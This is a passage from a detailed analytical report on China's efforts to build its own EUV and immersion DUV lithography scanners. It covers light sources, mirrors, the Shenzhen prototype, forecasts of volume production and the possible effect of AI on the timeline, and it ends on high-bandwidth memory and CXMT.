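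The German company Trumpf makes the laser, which weighs over 17 tonnes. Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, makes the droplet generator and the systems that control the plasma.

A curved mirror called the collector sits close to the plasma and gathers its light. Tin builds up on the mirror and dulls it. heise online's *EUV Lithography* names tin splashes as one reason EUV took so long to reach volume production. ASML protects the collector with a curtain of hydrogen, and it now typically lasts well over a year, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*.

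### Mirrors and vacuum

After the collector, the light travels through a vacuum from mirror to mirror. Each mirror is a stack of more than 100 layers, mostly alternating molybdenum and silicon. A single layer reflects very little EUV light, but if the layers are the right thickness, their reflections reinforce one another. Paul van Gerven, a journalist at Bits&Chips, puts the theoretical limit on a mirror's reflectivity at 74% and the record at 70.3%.

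These losses multiply with each reflection. A standard EUV scanner has four mirrors that shape the light and six that project the pattern, and the mask between them is also a mirror. If each reflects 70% of the light, only about 2% remains after all eleven reflections (0.7 to the eleventh power). If each reflected 65%, less than 0.9% would remain. With slightly worse mirrors, a Chinese scanner would therefore deliver less than half as much light to the wafer, however good its source.

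The mirrors also have to be so smooth that their bumps are less than an atom high. If a mirror were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be 1 mm tall, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. Zeiss makes all of these optics. It says a complete set for a standard EUV scanner has more than 35,000 parts and weighs about 3.5 tonnes.

### Stages, masks and resist

The moving stage that holds the wafer has to place it to within less than a nanometre and corrects its position 20,000 times a second, according to Nikkei Asia. The optics shrink the pattern by a factor of four, so the mask has to move four times as fast as the wafer. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a presentation by ASML staff, gives the alignment error for the NXE:3800E scanner as no more than 0.9 nm. SMEE's 2025 government contract requires only 15 nm.

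A defect buried in the mask's layers can print on every die, so mask makers need inspection machines that use EUV light. They may also protect the mask with a pellicle, a membrane thin enough for EUV to pass through. A pellicle that transmits 90% on each pass reduces the light by 19% overall, because the light passes through it on the way in and again on the way out.

A fab cannot easily make up for lost light by choosing a more sensitive resist, which needs a smaller dose. Each EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a photon from a DUV scanner, so the same dose contains about one-fourteenth as many photons. At 30 millijoules per square centimetre, a typical EUV dose, about 20 photons land on each square nanometre. A smaller dose delivers even fewer, and random variation in where they land then makes the lines rougher.

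Japanese companies lead in blank masks, mask inspection and EUV resist. China's tiny share of the simpler immersion resist market suggests that it is far behind in EUV resist. Nikkei Asia reports that local governments in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen subsidise work on it.

According to a November 2026 article on TMTPost, there are Chinese candidates for many of the other parts. The table combines the article's list with those of Nikkei Asia and Reuters.

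| Part | ASML's source | Chinese candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | Trumpf | Solid-state lasers, still in laboratories |
| Droplets and plasma control | Cymer | Langdao Silex |
| Collector and other mirrors | Zeiss | Changchun Institute of Optics |
| Vacuum equipment | Edwards, Pfeiffer, MKS | KYKY, SKY |
| Wafer stage | VDL | No EUV-grade product announced |
| Mask stage | ASML's own team in Connecticut | No EUV-grade product announced |

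A company can appear in the right-hand column without making anything as good as the part in the middle one.

### The Shenzhen prototype

The secret machine in Shenzhen is the only complete Chinese EUV prototype that outsiders know much about. Reuters' sources said engineers finished it in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's most advanced model is about the size of a school bus. The engineers tried to match ASML's dimensions, failed, and made the machine many times larger to get more power.

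The prototype had not yet made a working chip when Reuters described it in December 2025. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Both dates are for the first working chips, not volume production.

The optics were the prototype's main weakness. The team had struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. The Changchun institute, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the prototype operational by bringing the EUV light into its optical system, but one source said the optics still needed significant refinement.

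Reuters relied on unnamed sources, though several described the project independently. Asia Times reported that the Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, attacked the story but did not deny that the laboratory existed. Chinese media had already reported in March 2025 that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in Dongguan, the city next to Shenzhen. According to those reports, Harbin Institute of Technology supplied the light source, Changchun supplied the optics, and SMEE assembled the machine. The two stories may describe the same project.

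Little news of the machine has appeared since. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no dates. By early December, no one had publicly reported a working chip.

In *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, Stanciuc (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that China's domestic immersion DUV scanner uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses presumably reached China indirectly. If the report is right, Chinese engineers have not yet replaced German optics even in this older type of machine. That is discouraging for the EUV project, because EUV mirrors are harder to make than DUV lenses.

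### Recruitment and reverse engineering

Reuters' sources said the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers. Recruiters especially sought recently retired, Chinese-born engineers because they knew sensitive details and had fewer professional ties to lose. Since 2019, China has offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses that start at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home.

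The best-known recruit is Lin Nan, whom Reuters describes as ASML's former head of light source technology. But Asia Times calls Lin a scientist at ASML Research and says Lin left for a state laboratory in Shanghai in 2021. Lin's team there filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. Asia Times found no public evidence that Lin works on the Shenzhen machine.

ASML can do little about such moves. Its employees sign confidentiality agreements, but these are hard to enforce in China, and European privacy law limits how closely the company can track former employees. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer for stealing trade secrets. The engineer filed for bankruptcy and still does business in Beijing.

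The project takes parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through chains of companies that hide the final buyer. Auctions in China were still selling older ASML lithography equipment in October 2025. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble parts from DUV and EUV machines. A camera records each graduate's work, and those who succeed get a bonus.

Engineers can take a part apart to learn what it is made of and how it fits together, but not how Zeiss polished a mirror to within an atom's thickness or how many mirrors it rejected first. The supply of old parts is also limited, so salvage gets harder with every machine. Salvaged parts may be enough for a few prototypes, but a production line would need Chinese factories that could make new parts in quantity.

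### Langdao Silex and the 15-watt source

Langdao Silex, the start-up that unveiled a 15-watt EUV source in October 2026, has been much more open. It grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2024, and its source uses tin plasma, as ASML's do. The company's own staff gave the estimate of three to five years to mass production and made the claim of 90% Chinese parts at an industrial fair in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). TMTPost cites estimates by Chinese brokers that the source makes up 15–20% of an EUV scanner's value.

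The company's product page lists more than 15 watts of EUV light from a 1,000-watt laser, and over 100 hours of continuous running. ASML's most powerful commercial source produces 600 watts (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*).

The real gap may be larger, because Langdao does not say where it measured the 15 watts. ASML measures power at the entrance to the scanner, after the collector. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) reports that Langdao converts more than 2% of its laser energy to EUV. At exactly 2%, the plasma would emit 20 watts. A collector that caught all of it and reflected 70% would pass on 14 watts, and real collectors miss some of the light. So either the conversion is well above 2%, or Langdao measured the power before the collector.

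Power matters because it determines how long each wafer has to sit in the light:

time per wafer = handling time + (constant × dose / power)

ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C* specifies at least 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre, and at least 135 at a dose of 30. That is 21.2 seconds per wafer at the lower dose and 26.7 at the higher. The additional 10 millijoules take 5.5 seconds, so the full 30 take about 16.5, and the remaining 10.2 seconds go on moving and measuring the wafer. If that machine's source delivers about 250 watts, as ASML's did in 2018, the formula gives these speeds for the same scanner with other sources:

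| Source power | Wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm² |
|---|---|
| 15 watts (Langdao's figure) | 13 |
| 100 watts | 70 |
| 250 watts (ASML in 2018) | 135 |
| 600 watts (ASML now) | 211 |
| 1,000 watts (ASML's demonstration) | 252 |

With a light source of 600 watts or more, handling takes up most of the time, so ASML also has to make its stages faster. It expects to reach 330 wafers an hour with the 1,000-watt source by 2030, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips* (2026).

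At 15 watts, the scanner spends nearly all of its time exposing wafers, so its speed is almost proportional to power. Thirteen wafers an hour would be far too slow for a company that competes with TSMC, but could still be useful to a government that cared little about cost. One machine could process about 4,400 wafers a year, assuming, as in the earlier example, that each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and the scanner runs 80% of the time. Twelve such machines would match one scanner that exposed 150 wafers an hour.

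That calculation assumes the Chinese scanner has ASML's mirrors and stages, which China does not have. With mirrors that reflected 65% of the light, the speed would fall to about six wafers an hour. The calculation also assumes about 7,000 hours of operation a year, but Langdao advertises runs of just over 100 hours. Maas and colleagues describe thousands of hours of reliability tests on the parts of one new ASML source before it shipped. Reliability may therefore be a more serious problem for Langdao than power, because a buyer could partly make up for low power by using more machines.

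Engineers could still use Langdao's weak light source to test resists, masks and mirrors while others work on a stronger one. TMTPost says Langdao's source can already expose test patterns. Langdao is also developing a high-power model, FlintMicro, which it says has passed the proof-of-principle stage.

### Other ways to make the light

Lin's group uses a solid-state laser instead of the carbon dioxide laser that ASML buys from Trumpf. China has a large solid-state laser industry, and the choice avoids patents on the ASML design. In a 2025 paper, the group reported converting 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light, slightly more than the 3.2% a Dutch research centre achieved in a similar experiment in 2019. Asia Times gives the commercial standard as 5.5%, and the group thinks its method could reach 6%.

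A strong source needs high laser power as well as efficiency. The laser's pulses carried up to 0.6 joules each. Firing such pulses 50,000 times a second would require an average power of 30 kilowatts. Asia Times compares the laser used in the experiment to those that remove tattoos.

At Harbin Institute of Technology, Zhao Yongpeng's group vaporises tin with a laser and then passes a strong electric current through the vapour, which heats it into a plasma. This discharge source is smaller and simpler than ASML's, since electricity does most of the heating and the laser can be less powerful. Chinese media report an output of around 100 watts, which would be enough for about 70 wafers an hour by the calculation above.

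Hutcheson (2025), in *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*, dismisses the Chinese device as a version of 15-year-old Western technology that is 20 times less powerful, which would put it nearer 30 watts than 100. ASML's side of the industry has tried discharge sources, including in a scanner that went to the Belgian research centre imec in 2011. The electrodes sit close to the plasma, which heats and erodes them, and this gets worse as the power rises. Discharge sources are now mostly used to inspect masks and test resists. Hutcheson also objects to the cost, because a fab with weaker sources needs more scanners and a larger building to hold them.

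Researchers at Tsinghua University want to replace the plasma with a particle accelerator. Electrons circulating in a ring emit light whenever magnets bend their path. Normally each electron radiates independently, so doubling their number doubles the light. The Tsinghua scheme, called steady-state microbunching, uses a laser to gather the electrons into clumps shorter than the wavelength of the light they emit. The electrons in a clump then radiate in step, so doubling their number quadruples the light. In principle, a ring could deliver more than a kilowatt of EUV with no tin to foul the mirrors.

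In 2021 the Tsinghua group and German colleagues demonstrated the basic mechanism at a storage ring in Berlin. They used one laser pulse and showed that the electrons were still in clumps after a full turn of the ring. They did not produce EUV light, and a working source would have to keep the clumps together turn after turn for months. A ring would also be the size of a large building, and a fault in it could stop every scanner it fed.

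News stories sometimes confuse this proposal with the High Energy Photon Source, a large research synchrotron near Beijing. Hutcheson considers synchrotrons very useful for research but impractical for manufacturing. That is persuasive for conventional rings like the one near Beijing. Microbunching is meant to overcome their low output, so it should be judged separately, but it is the least developed of the Chinese routes.

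### How much copying helps

ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years on EUV research, partly to find out what would work. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that Chinese engineers "aren't starting from zero" because commercial EUV already exists. They know that tin plasma can power a production scanner, that flattening the tin droplet first increases the light output, and that hydrogen can keep the collector mirror clean. They can also aim for ASML's 2018 machine instead of its current one. Koch has no doubt that a Chinese light source is technically feasible and questions only the timing.

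The sceptics mostly accept that the physics is known, but object that the parts have to work together, at full power, for months. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told Nikkei Asia that it would be extremely difficult for anyone to reproduce an EUV machine in just a few years, although he has an obvious interest in saying so. Andreas Erdmann of the Fraunhofer institute IISB in Germany, who has less of an interest, says a lithography company must master mechanics, electronics, chemistry, mathematics and computation as well as optics. The South Korean experts interviewed by Jo doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade.

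Improving one part can also make another worse. A stronger laser produces more EUV light but throws more tin at the collector and heats the mirrors, which bend slightly and blur the pattern. ASML has spent years adjusting these parts to one another, and a copy made with different parts needs its own adjustments.

China is not copying ASML's scanner exactly. The Shenzhen machine is far larger, and Lin's group uses a different kind of laser. Each difference avoids a part that China cannot buy or make, but gives up some of the benefit of following a design that works.

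Copying probably saves the most time before the first working prototype, when engineers are still choosing between approaches. According to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, ASML took about 18 years to get from its prototype to commercial production and almost ran out of money in that time. It spent most of those years making the machine powerful, clean and reliable enough to use. Former ASML employees can help China do this work faster, but China still has to do it.

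## When China could print chips in volume with its own scanners

The most detailed public forecast of Chinese lithography comes from AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which published it in June 2026. The forecast estimates when Chinese immersion DUV scanners that can make 7 nm chips and Chinese EUV scanners that can make 5 nm chips will each be in large-scale commercial use.

The group measures how long ASML and its customers took to reach each milestone and adds that time to a starting date for China. It chooses that date in two ways.

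### The sums

The first method is to count from when an industry began working on a technology. Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production with immersion DUV 30 years later, in 2018. The Chinese equivalent of 1988 is 2002, when SMEE started. The count can also begin when each company sold its first DUV machine, which was in 1991 for ASML and 2011 for SMEE. ASML's sale came 27 years before TSMC's 7 nm production.

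EUV development took 23 years, counting from the American research consortium that began in 1997, which ASML later joined, to TSMC's first 5 nm chips in 2020. China's count could start in 2015, when a national plan named EUV as a goal, or in about 2021, when Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences began working on it together.

- 7 nm immersion DUV: 2002 + 30 = 2032, or 2011 + 27 = 2038
- 5 nm EUV: 2015 + 23 = 2038, or 2021 + 23 = 2044

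The second method matches China's best machine to an old ASML model. AI Futures Project judges that the immersion scanner SMIC was testing in 2025 resembled ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took another 8 years to release the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, and TSMC was producing 7 nm chips 11 years after the 2007 machines. The group compares the Shenzhen EUV prototype to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5 nm production.

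- 7 nm immersion DUV: 2025 + 8 = 2033, or 2025 + 11 = 2036
- 5 nm EUV: 2025 + 12 = 2037, or 2025 + 14 = 2039

AI Futures Project concludes that forecasts should start from the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. It would then move these dates earlier or later to account for differences between China and ASML, but it does not say by how much.

### How much depends on the starting date

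The ranges look too narrow because they reflect only a few of the possible ways to match China's progress to ASML's. ASML shipped its first dry scanner with 193 nm light in 1998, 20 years before TSMC's 7 nm chips. SMEE built a prototype of such a scanner in 2011, so the same 20-year gap gives 2031. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004, 14 years before TSMC's 7 nm chips. Chinese engineers had one on trial in 2025, so the same 14-year gap gives 2039. AI Futures Project rejects the first match because it found no evidence that SMEE ever shipped its dry scanner.

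It is even less certain which stage of ASML's history China's EUV project has reached. Techzine's *How close is China’s EUV project to eliminating ASML’s monopoly?* places China somewhere between ASML's first prototype in 2001 and its first delivery to TSMC in 2010. Adding ASML's remaining 19 or 10 years to 2025 puts volume production in China anywhere from 2035 to 2044. The Shenzhen machine is not known to have made a working chip, so 2001 may be the better match.

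The DUV calculations have a more basic problem. In 2007 chipmakers were still several nodes away from 7 nm, and ASML improved its scanners as its customers needed them. Some of the 11 years from 2007 to 2018 therefore reflect how fast the whole industry was shrinking transistors, and a better scanner would not have brought TSMC's 7 nm chips forward by much. SMIC, by contrast, already has a 7 nm process and wants the scanners now. The problem affects the EUV calculations less, because chipmakers were waiting for ASML to make EUV work.

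Both methods also assume that China will move at ASML's pace. Samsung closed the gap in memory chips by moving about 1.5 times as fast as the leaders, but it could buy its equipment abroad. The table shows how the second method's dates change if China moves at different speeds.

| Chinese pace relative to ASML's | 7 nm immersion DUV | 5 nm EUV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2036–2040 | 2041–2044 |
| 1 | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |
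| 1.5 | 2030–2032 | 2033–2034 |
| 2 | 2029–2031 | 2031–2032 |

One precedent isn't enough to estimate how likely each row is, so the forecast has to rest on specific reasons to expect China to be faster or slower.

### Reasons to expect a faster pace

China can avoid some dead ends by copying a known design. ASML, for example, tried xenon as fuel for its EUV light source before settling on tin. Hiring people from ASML also helps. In a 2021 CSET survey cited by AI Futures Project, seven experts rated skilled people about as important to Chinese toolmakers as investment, blueprints and machines to reverse-engineer combined. China has also hacked ASML and related institutions several times, and ASML said in its 2023 annual report that attacks were becoming more frequent.

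The second method already accounts for part of these advantages. The Shenzhen prototype existed by 2025 because recruits and salvaged parts helped build it. Counting their help again to shorten the estimate for the years after 2025 is justified only if they speed up the later work as much as the earlier work. They probably don't, since most of the remaining work is making the machine reliable.

Money and demand could make more difference to those later years. ASML's suppliers had to be persuaded that EUV would pay before they invested in it, while Chinese suppliers can get state funding without a business case. ASML's first EUV customers mostly made smartphone chips and bought tens of machines a year. AI Futures Project thinks Chinese companies, which want AI chips, could need more than 100 machines a year. According to James, more than 3,000 researchers are working on China's EUV programme,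 so several teams can try different solutions at once.

### Reasons to expect a slower pace

A scanner improves when a fab runs thousands of wafers through it and tells the toolmaker what went wrong. Chinese fabs have been reluctant to do this with domestic scanners. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in its fab. This is less of an obstacle now that SMIC is testing a domestic scanner and the government requires fabs to buy half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers. But SMIC has less experience than TSMC, so its engineers may find it harder to tell whether the scanner or another step ruined a wafer.

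ASML could also choose suppliers that already led the world, such as Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers. Many of China's suppliers grew out of university laboratories and have never made their parts in commercial quantities.

Even a good scanner depends on other products, including a coater track, a laser and resist. The coater track spreads resist on each wafer, bakes it and develops it after exposure, and must work in step with the scanner. Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market for coater tracks in 2022 and puts its share at 100% for EUV, according to James. Its Chinese rival Kingsemi has reached 28 nm and is aiming for 14 nm. The best Chinese laser for a 193 nm scanner is a prototype meant for 65 nm and 90 nm machines. The chairman of Xuzhou B&C, a resist maker, expects mass production of China's most important advanced resists to take about five more years.

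A fully Chinese production line can't run until the last of these parts is ready. Suppose it needs five difficult products, each with a 70% chance of being ready by 2033. If the chances are independent, there is only a 17% chance that all five will be ready by then (0.7 to the fifth power). Chinese companies can fill some gaps with imports for as long as foreign governments allow it, so China could reach the AI Futures Project milestones years before it has an independent supply.

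### Other forecasts, restated

Most other forecasters date something else. Their numbers become comparable only after some conversion.

UBS analysts compared patents on light sources and lasers and found China at about the level ASML had reached in 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. ASML took another 15 years to reach EUV mass production, so at the same pace China would reach it in 2041. UBS says only that a viable Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within ten years, or before about 2036. TNW's headline makes that claim sound much weaker by saying "this decade". Patents show what engineers are working on but are weak evidence of reliability. The comparison also leaves out optics, the main weakness of the Shenzhen prototype.

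UBS expects China's immersion DUV scanners to reach high-volume production in two to five years, or 2028 to 2031, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Neither account mentions 7 nm chips, so China could be making many scanners that fabs use only for older nodes.

ASML's Christophe Fouquet told a Dutch newspaper in 2024 that the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West (Tom's Hardware, *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*). He gave the same figure on a podcast in November 2026 (凤凰网, *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远*, 2026). In September, a senior Zeiss manager put China about 15 years behind in the most advanced equipment (*EUV-Lithografie-Technologie*, 2026).

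Fouquet's estimate of 10 to 15 years gives different dates depending on how it is read. If he means that Chinese fabs will follow TSMC's 2020 start with 5 nm EUV by 10 to 15 years, they will reach the milestone between 2030 and 2035. If he means that China needs another 10 to 15 years from now, as the Chinese headline puts it, they will reach it between 2036 and 2041. Fouquet was talking about chipmaking as a whole and may have meant neither.

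**Dylan Patel** of SemiAnalysis predicted that in 2030 China would have working pre-commercial EUV machines but could not yet make them in volume. Patel said ASML took five to seven years to get from that stage to mass production. The same delay would put Chinese EUV in volume use between 2035 and 2037, close to the AI Futures Project range. The main disagreement is over DUV. Patel said China would "for sure" have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030 and thought it might be making about 100 a year by then, but called this number "a shot in the dark". If the figure refers to immersion machines, output would have to grow by about 70% a year from the 20 planned for 2027.

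The RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd gave a 37% chance of a fast Chinese immersion scanner before 2026. No such machine had appeared in public by the deadline, so the forecast was on the right side of 50%. *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compares the crowd's forecasts with those of an expert panel that RAND asked the same lithography questions. The panel did slightly better, according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the report (2026). Only the question about 2026 could have been settled by then, so the results are weak evidence for trusting either group about 2030, the deadline for the productive EUV machine to which the crowd gave a 45% chance.

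Forecasters on Metaculus gave an 80% chance in September 2025 that some fab would use a Chinese immersion scanner in volume production before 2028. Production at any node would count, so they could be right even if 7 nm production with Chinese scanners took until 2035. They also gave an 87% chance that a Chinese fab would have a volume EUV process before 2033. That fits the other forecasts only if they are counting on ASML's scanners or expect China to develop its own more than 1.5 times as fast as ASML did.

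**Chinese plans.** Beijing is aiming for a first working EUV chip in 2028, though 2030 is likelier. Adding Patel's five to seven years to those dates puts volume production between 2033 and 2037. For DUV, AI Futures Project cites a proposal by Chinese academics and chip executives for the five-year plan that ends in 2030. The proposal calls for stable 14 nm production and a trial run of a fully domestic 7 nm line. If the trial run happens in 2030, large-scale 7 nm production would probably follow in the early 2030s, a little earlier than most of the base-rate dates.

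| Forecaster | 7 nm immersion DUV in large-scale use | 5 nm EUV in large-scale use |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, from industry starts | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| AI Futures Project, from matched machines | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |
| UBS | 2028–2031 at the earliest | After 2036 |
| Fouquet | No date | 2030–2035 or 2036–2041 |
| Patel | Around 2030, if the machines can do 7 nm | 2035–2037 |
| Metaculus | No date for 7 nm | 87% before 2033, with anyone's scanners |
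| Chinese plans | Early 2030s | 2033–2037 |

### Whether the July 2026 news changes the DUV date

A month after the AI Futures Project forecast, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a Chinese company was manufacturing immersion scanners. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day. The first machines are only for testing, whereas the forecast was about large-scale 7 nm production and did not give the mid-2030s as the earliest date. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) nevertheless presented the forecast as out of date after barely a month. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, more accurately describes a move towards limited commercial deployment.

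The forecast's second method already included a Chinese counterpart to ASML's NXT:1950i by about 2027. Sources date the 1950i's release to 2008 or 2009, so the NXT:1980Di came six or seven years after it and TSMC's 7 nm chips nine or ten years after it. If the Aishengna scanner of 2026 is as good as the 1950i, the same intervals give a range of 2032 to 2036, compared with 2033 to 2036 in the original forecast.

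A better reason to expect an earlier date is that SMIC already has a 7 nm process, which TSMC still had to develop in 2007. The Chinese scanner still has to become fast, reliable and accurate enough to replace the imported scanners SMIC uses now. A few dozen such scanners would match SMIC's present 7 nm output. Given a guaranteed market and several years of testing, large-scale use seems more likely in the early 2030s than in 2035 or later. Large-scale use before 2030 would require the first or second version of the machine to align layers well enough for 7 nm, and nobody outside the programme has seen evidence that it can.

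Chinese scanners could also raise output of 7 nm chips before they can print the finest layers. Many layers of an advanced chip are fairly coarse, and if SMIC used domestic machines for those, it could keep its ASML scanners for the finest ones.

### What AI could speed up

Better AI gives China an advantage that ASML did not have in the 2010s. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, and AI Futures Project thinks today's coding agents could already help write them. Later systems might choose more informative experiments, run laboratories automatically, and simulate the plasma or the optics well enough to replace some experiments. The group calls the size of this effect a large source of uncertainty and makes no adjustment for it.

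A rough calculation with invented shares shows why AI's effect could be large but limited. Suppose EUV would take 11 years without AI, from 2026 to 2037, with 40% of that time spent on design, software and analysis, 40% on experiments, and 20% on building factories and proving that the machines are reliable. Suppose also that AI's full speed-up starts at once. If AI made design, software and analysis ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the project would take about 7 years and finish in 2033. If AI also halved the number of experiments, the project would take just under 5 years and finish in 2031. Unless AI shortened the other work too, the project could not finish before 2032, however fast the design work became.

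ASML's collector mirrors last well over a year, and engineers can confirm that a Chinese mirror does too only by running it for about that long. A wafer takes three months or more to pass through the fab, so engineers can complete only about four rounds of trials a year if each depends on the results of the last. They can shorten many trials by processing only a few layers, and they can run several at once. But outsiders know of only one complete Chinese EUV prototype, and teams that want to test a mirror or a resist in it have to take turns.

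Factories are also slow to build. TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold* reports that about 200 main suppliers and 2,000 companies contribute to ASML's EUV machines, and that ASML cannot raise output just by spending more on assembly plants. According to 凤凰网, ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025, expects to deliver about 65 in 2026 and plans to add just under 30% in 2027. That is fast growth for such a complicated product, but ASML has a finished design and experienced suppliers, while China would have to train its suppliers first.

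China may also have less AI to use. Patel expects American AI companies to pull further ahead in computing power, and thinks Chinese developers will find it harder to learn from American models that hide their reasoning. ASML will use AI too, but that affects only how far behind China remains, not when it reaches 5 nm.

AI should therefore bring the EUV dates forward more than the DUV dates. The DUV scanner already exists, and most of the remaining work is testing it in fabs. EUV still has years of design problems that better simulation could help solve. If AI research tools improve quickly, a reasonable central estimate for EUV moves from the late 2030s to the mid-2030s, and the early 2030s become possible. A forecaster who expects AI to run physical laboratories and factories by then should choose an even earlier date.

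### What to watch

AI Futures Project advises readers to give little weight to announcements about single machines and to look for scanners that process real wafers in fabs. James suggests three tests: production wafers from an Aishengna machine with published speed and yield, deliveries close to the 20 planned for 2027, and a first exposed wafer from the Shenzhen prototype before 2028. The table lists other tests and what each would imply.

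| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Aishengna delivers about 20 scanners in 2027 | China can build scanners in series, though perhaps only for older nodes |
| SMIC uses them for the finest layers of 7 nm chips, with yields close to those from ASML machines | Large-scale 7 nm use by about 2030 |
| Aishengna delivers only a handful in 2027, or SMIC keeps them on coarse layers | The mid-2030s remain a good estimate for DUV |
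| Fabs qualify Chinese coater tracks, lasers and immersion resist at 14 nm or below | Independent DUV production is getting close |
| The Shenzhen machine makes working chips by 2028 | EUV in volume by about 2033–2035, if ASML's five to seven years apply |
| A chipmaker installs several EUV machines in its own fab | The long work on reliability has begun in earnest |
| No Chinese EUV machine has made a chip by 2031 | The late 2030s or 2040s |

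Some of these signs will be hard to see. SMIC does not publish its yields, and the EUV project is secret, so a lack of news is only weak evidence of a lack of progress. A sale also doesn't prove that a scanner works, because a fab can buy a domestic one to meet the government's quota and leave it idle. A second order from a fab that has already filled its quota would be better evidence that the first machine worked.

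## High-bandwidth memory as a separate obstacle

More scanners would let SMIC print more logic dies, but every AI chip also needs memory. In 2026 Chinese AI chip production is held back more by a shortage of memory than by a shortage of scanners. The memory in most demand is HBM. It can be made without EUV, as Micron did with its HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The difficult parts are making thousands of connections through each die and joining the dies without ruining too many of them.

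### Why AI chips need HBM

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, from memory. Suppose the weights take up 100 gigabytes and the chip is serving one user. If the chip can read 4 terabytes a second, it can read the weights 40 times a second, so it produces at most 40 tokens a second however fast its arithmetic is. At 1.6 terabytes a second, the limit is 16. Serving many users at once raises the total number of tokens per second, because the chip can read the weights once to produce a token for every user, but it must also store and read each user's conversation.

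HBM is fast because it sends data over many wires at once. A memory module in a PC has 64 data lines, while an HBM3E stack has 1,024. Each HBM3E line carries up to 9.6 billion bits a second under the industry standard, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. One stack can therefore deliver about 1.2 terabytes a second (1,024 × 9.6 / 8 ≈ 1,229 gigabytes).

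### How a stack is made

HBM starts as DRAM dies on a wafer, made with much the same lithography, etching and deposition as a processor. The fab also etches deep holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to form vertical wires called through-silicon vias. These take up space, so an HBM die is larger than an ordinary DRAM die of the same capacity.

The manufacturer then glues the wafer to a support and grinds away its back until the copper is exposed. The remaining silicon is around a twentieth of a millimetre thick, so it cracks and warps easily. After testing the dies and cutting them apart, the manufacturer stacks the good ones on a base die, which passes data between the memory and the processor. Heat and pressure join tiny solder bumps on each die to the one below. A filler between the dies holds the stack together and helps heat escape. Finally, the manufacturer tests the whole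 stack at full speed. Eight dies of 3 gigabytes each make a 24-gigabyte stack, and twelve make a 36-gigabyte one.

One bad layer can ruin a stack, including all the good dies in it. If each layer succeeds with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ:

| Success per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
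| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% | 19% |

Designers add spare vias, so real stacks still work despite some faults. The calculation still shows why a new manufacturer can start with very low yields and improve quickly. Raising the success rate per layer from 90% to 95% increases the output of eight-layer stacks by about half.

### The three leaders

SK Hynix took 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (rounded), according to Counterpoint Research figures in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). All three now mass-produce HBM4, the generation after HBM3E, though HBM3E still brings in most of the revenue. Samsung was already sending customers samples of the next version, HBM4E, in July, according to ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026). SK Hynix expects memory to stay scarce until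 2030.

The same three companies were the only known HBM producers when the United States restricted sales to China in December 2024, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026). Their ranking by market share is probably less stable. According to SemiAnalysis, Samsung had so much HBM to sell to China before the restrictions because it had failed to get its HBM into Western AI chips. Its one-third share in 2026 suggests that it has since recovered. An inspector would care more about the number of producers than their ranking, and a fourth is now starting production.

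### CXMT's progress

CXMT is already the fourth-largest maker of ordinary DRAM. Its share of world revenue rose from 5% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

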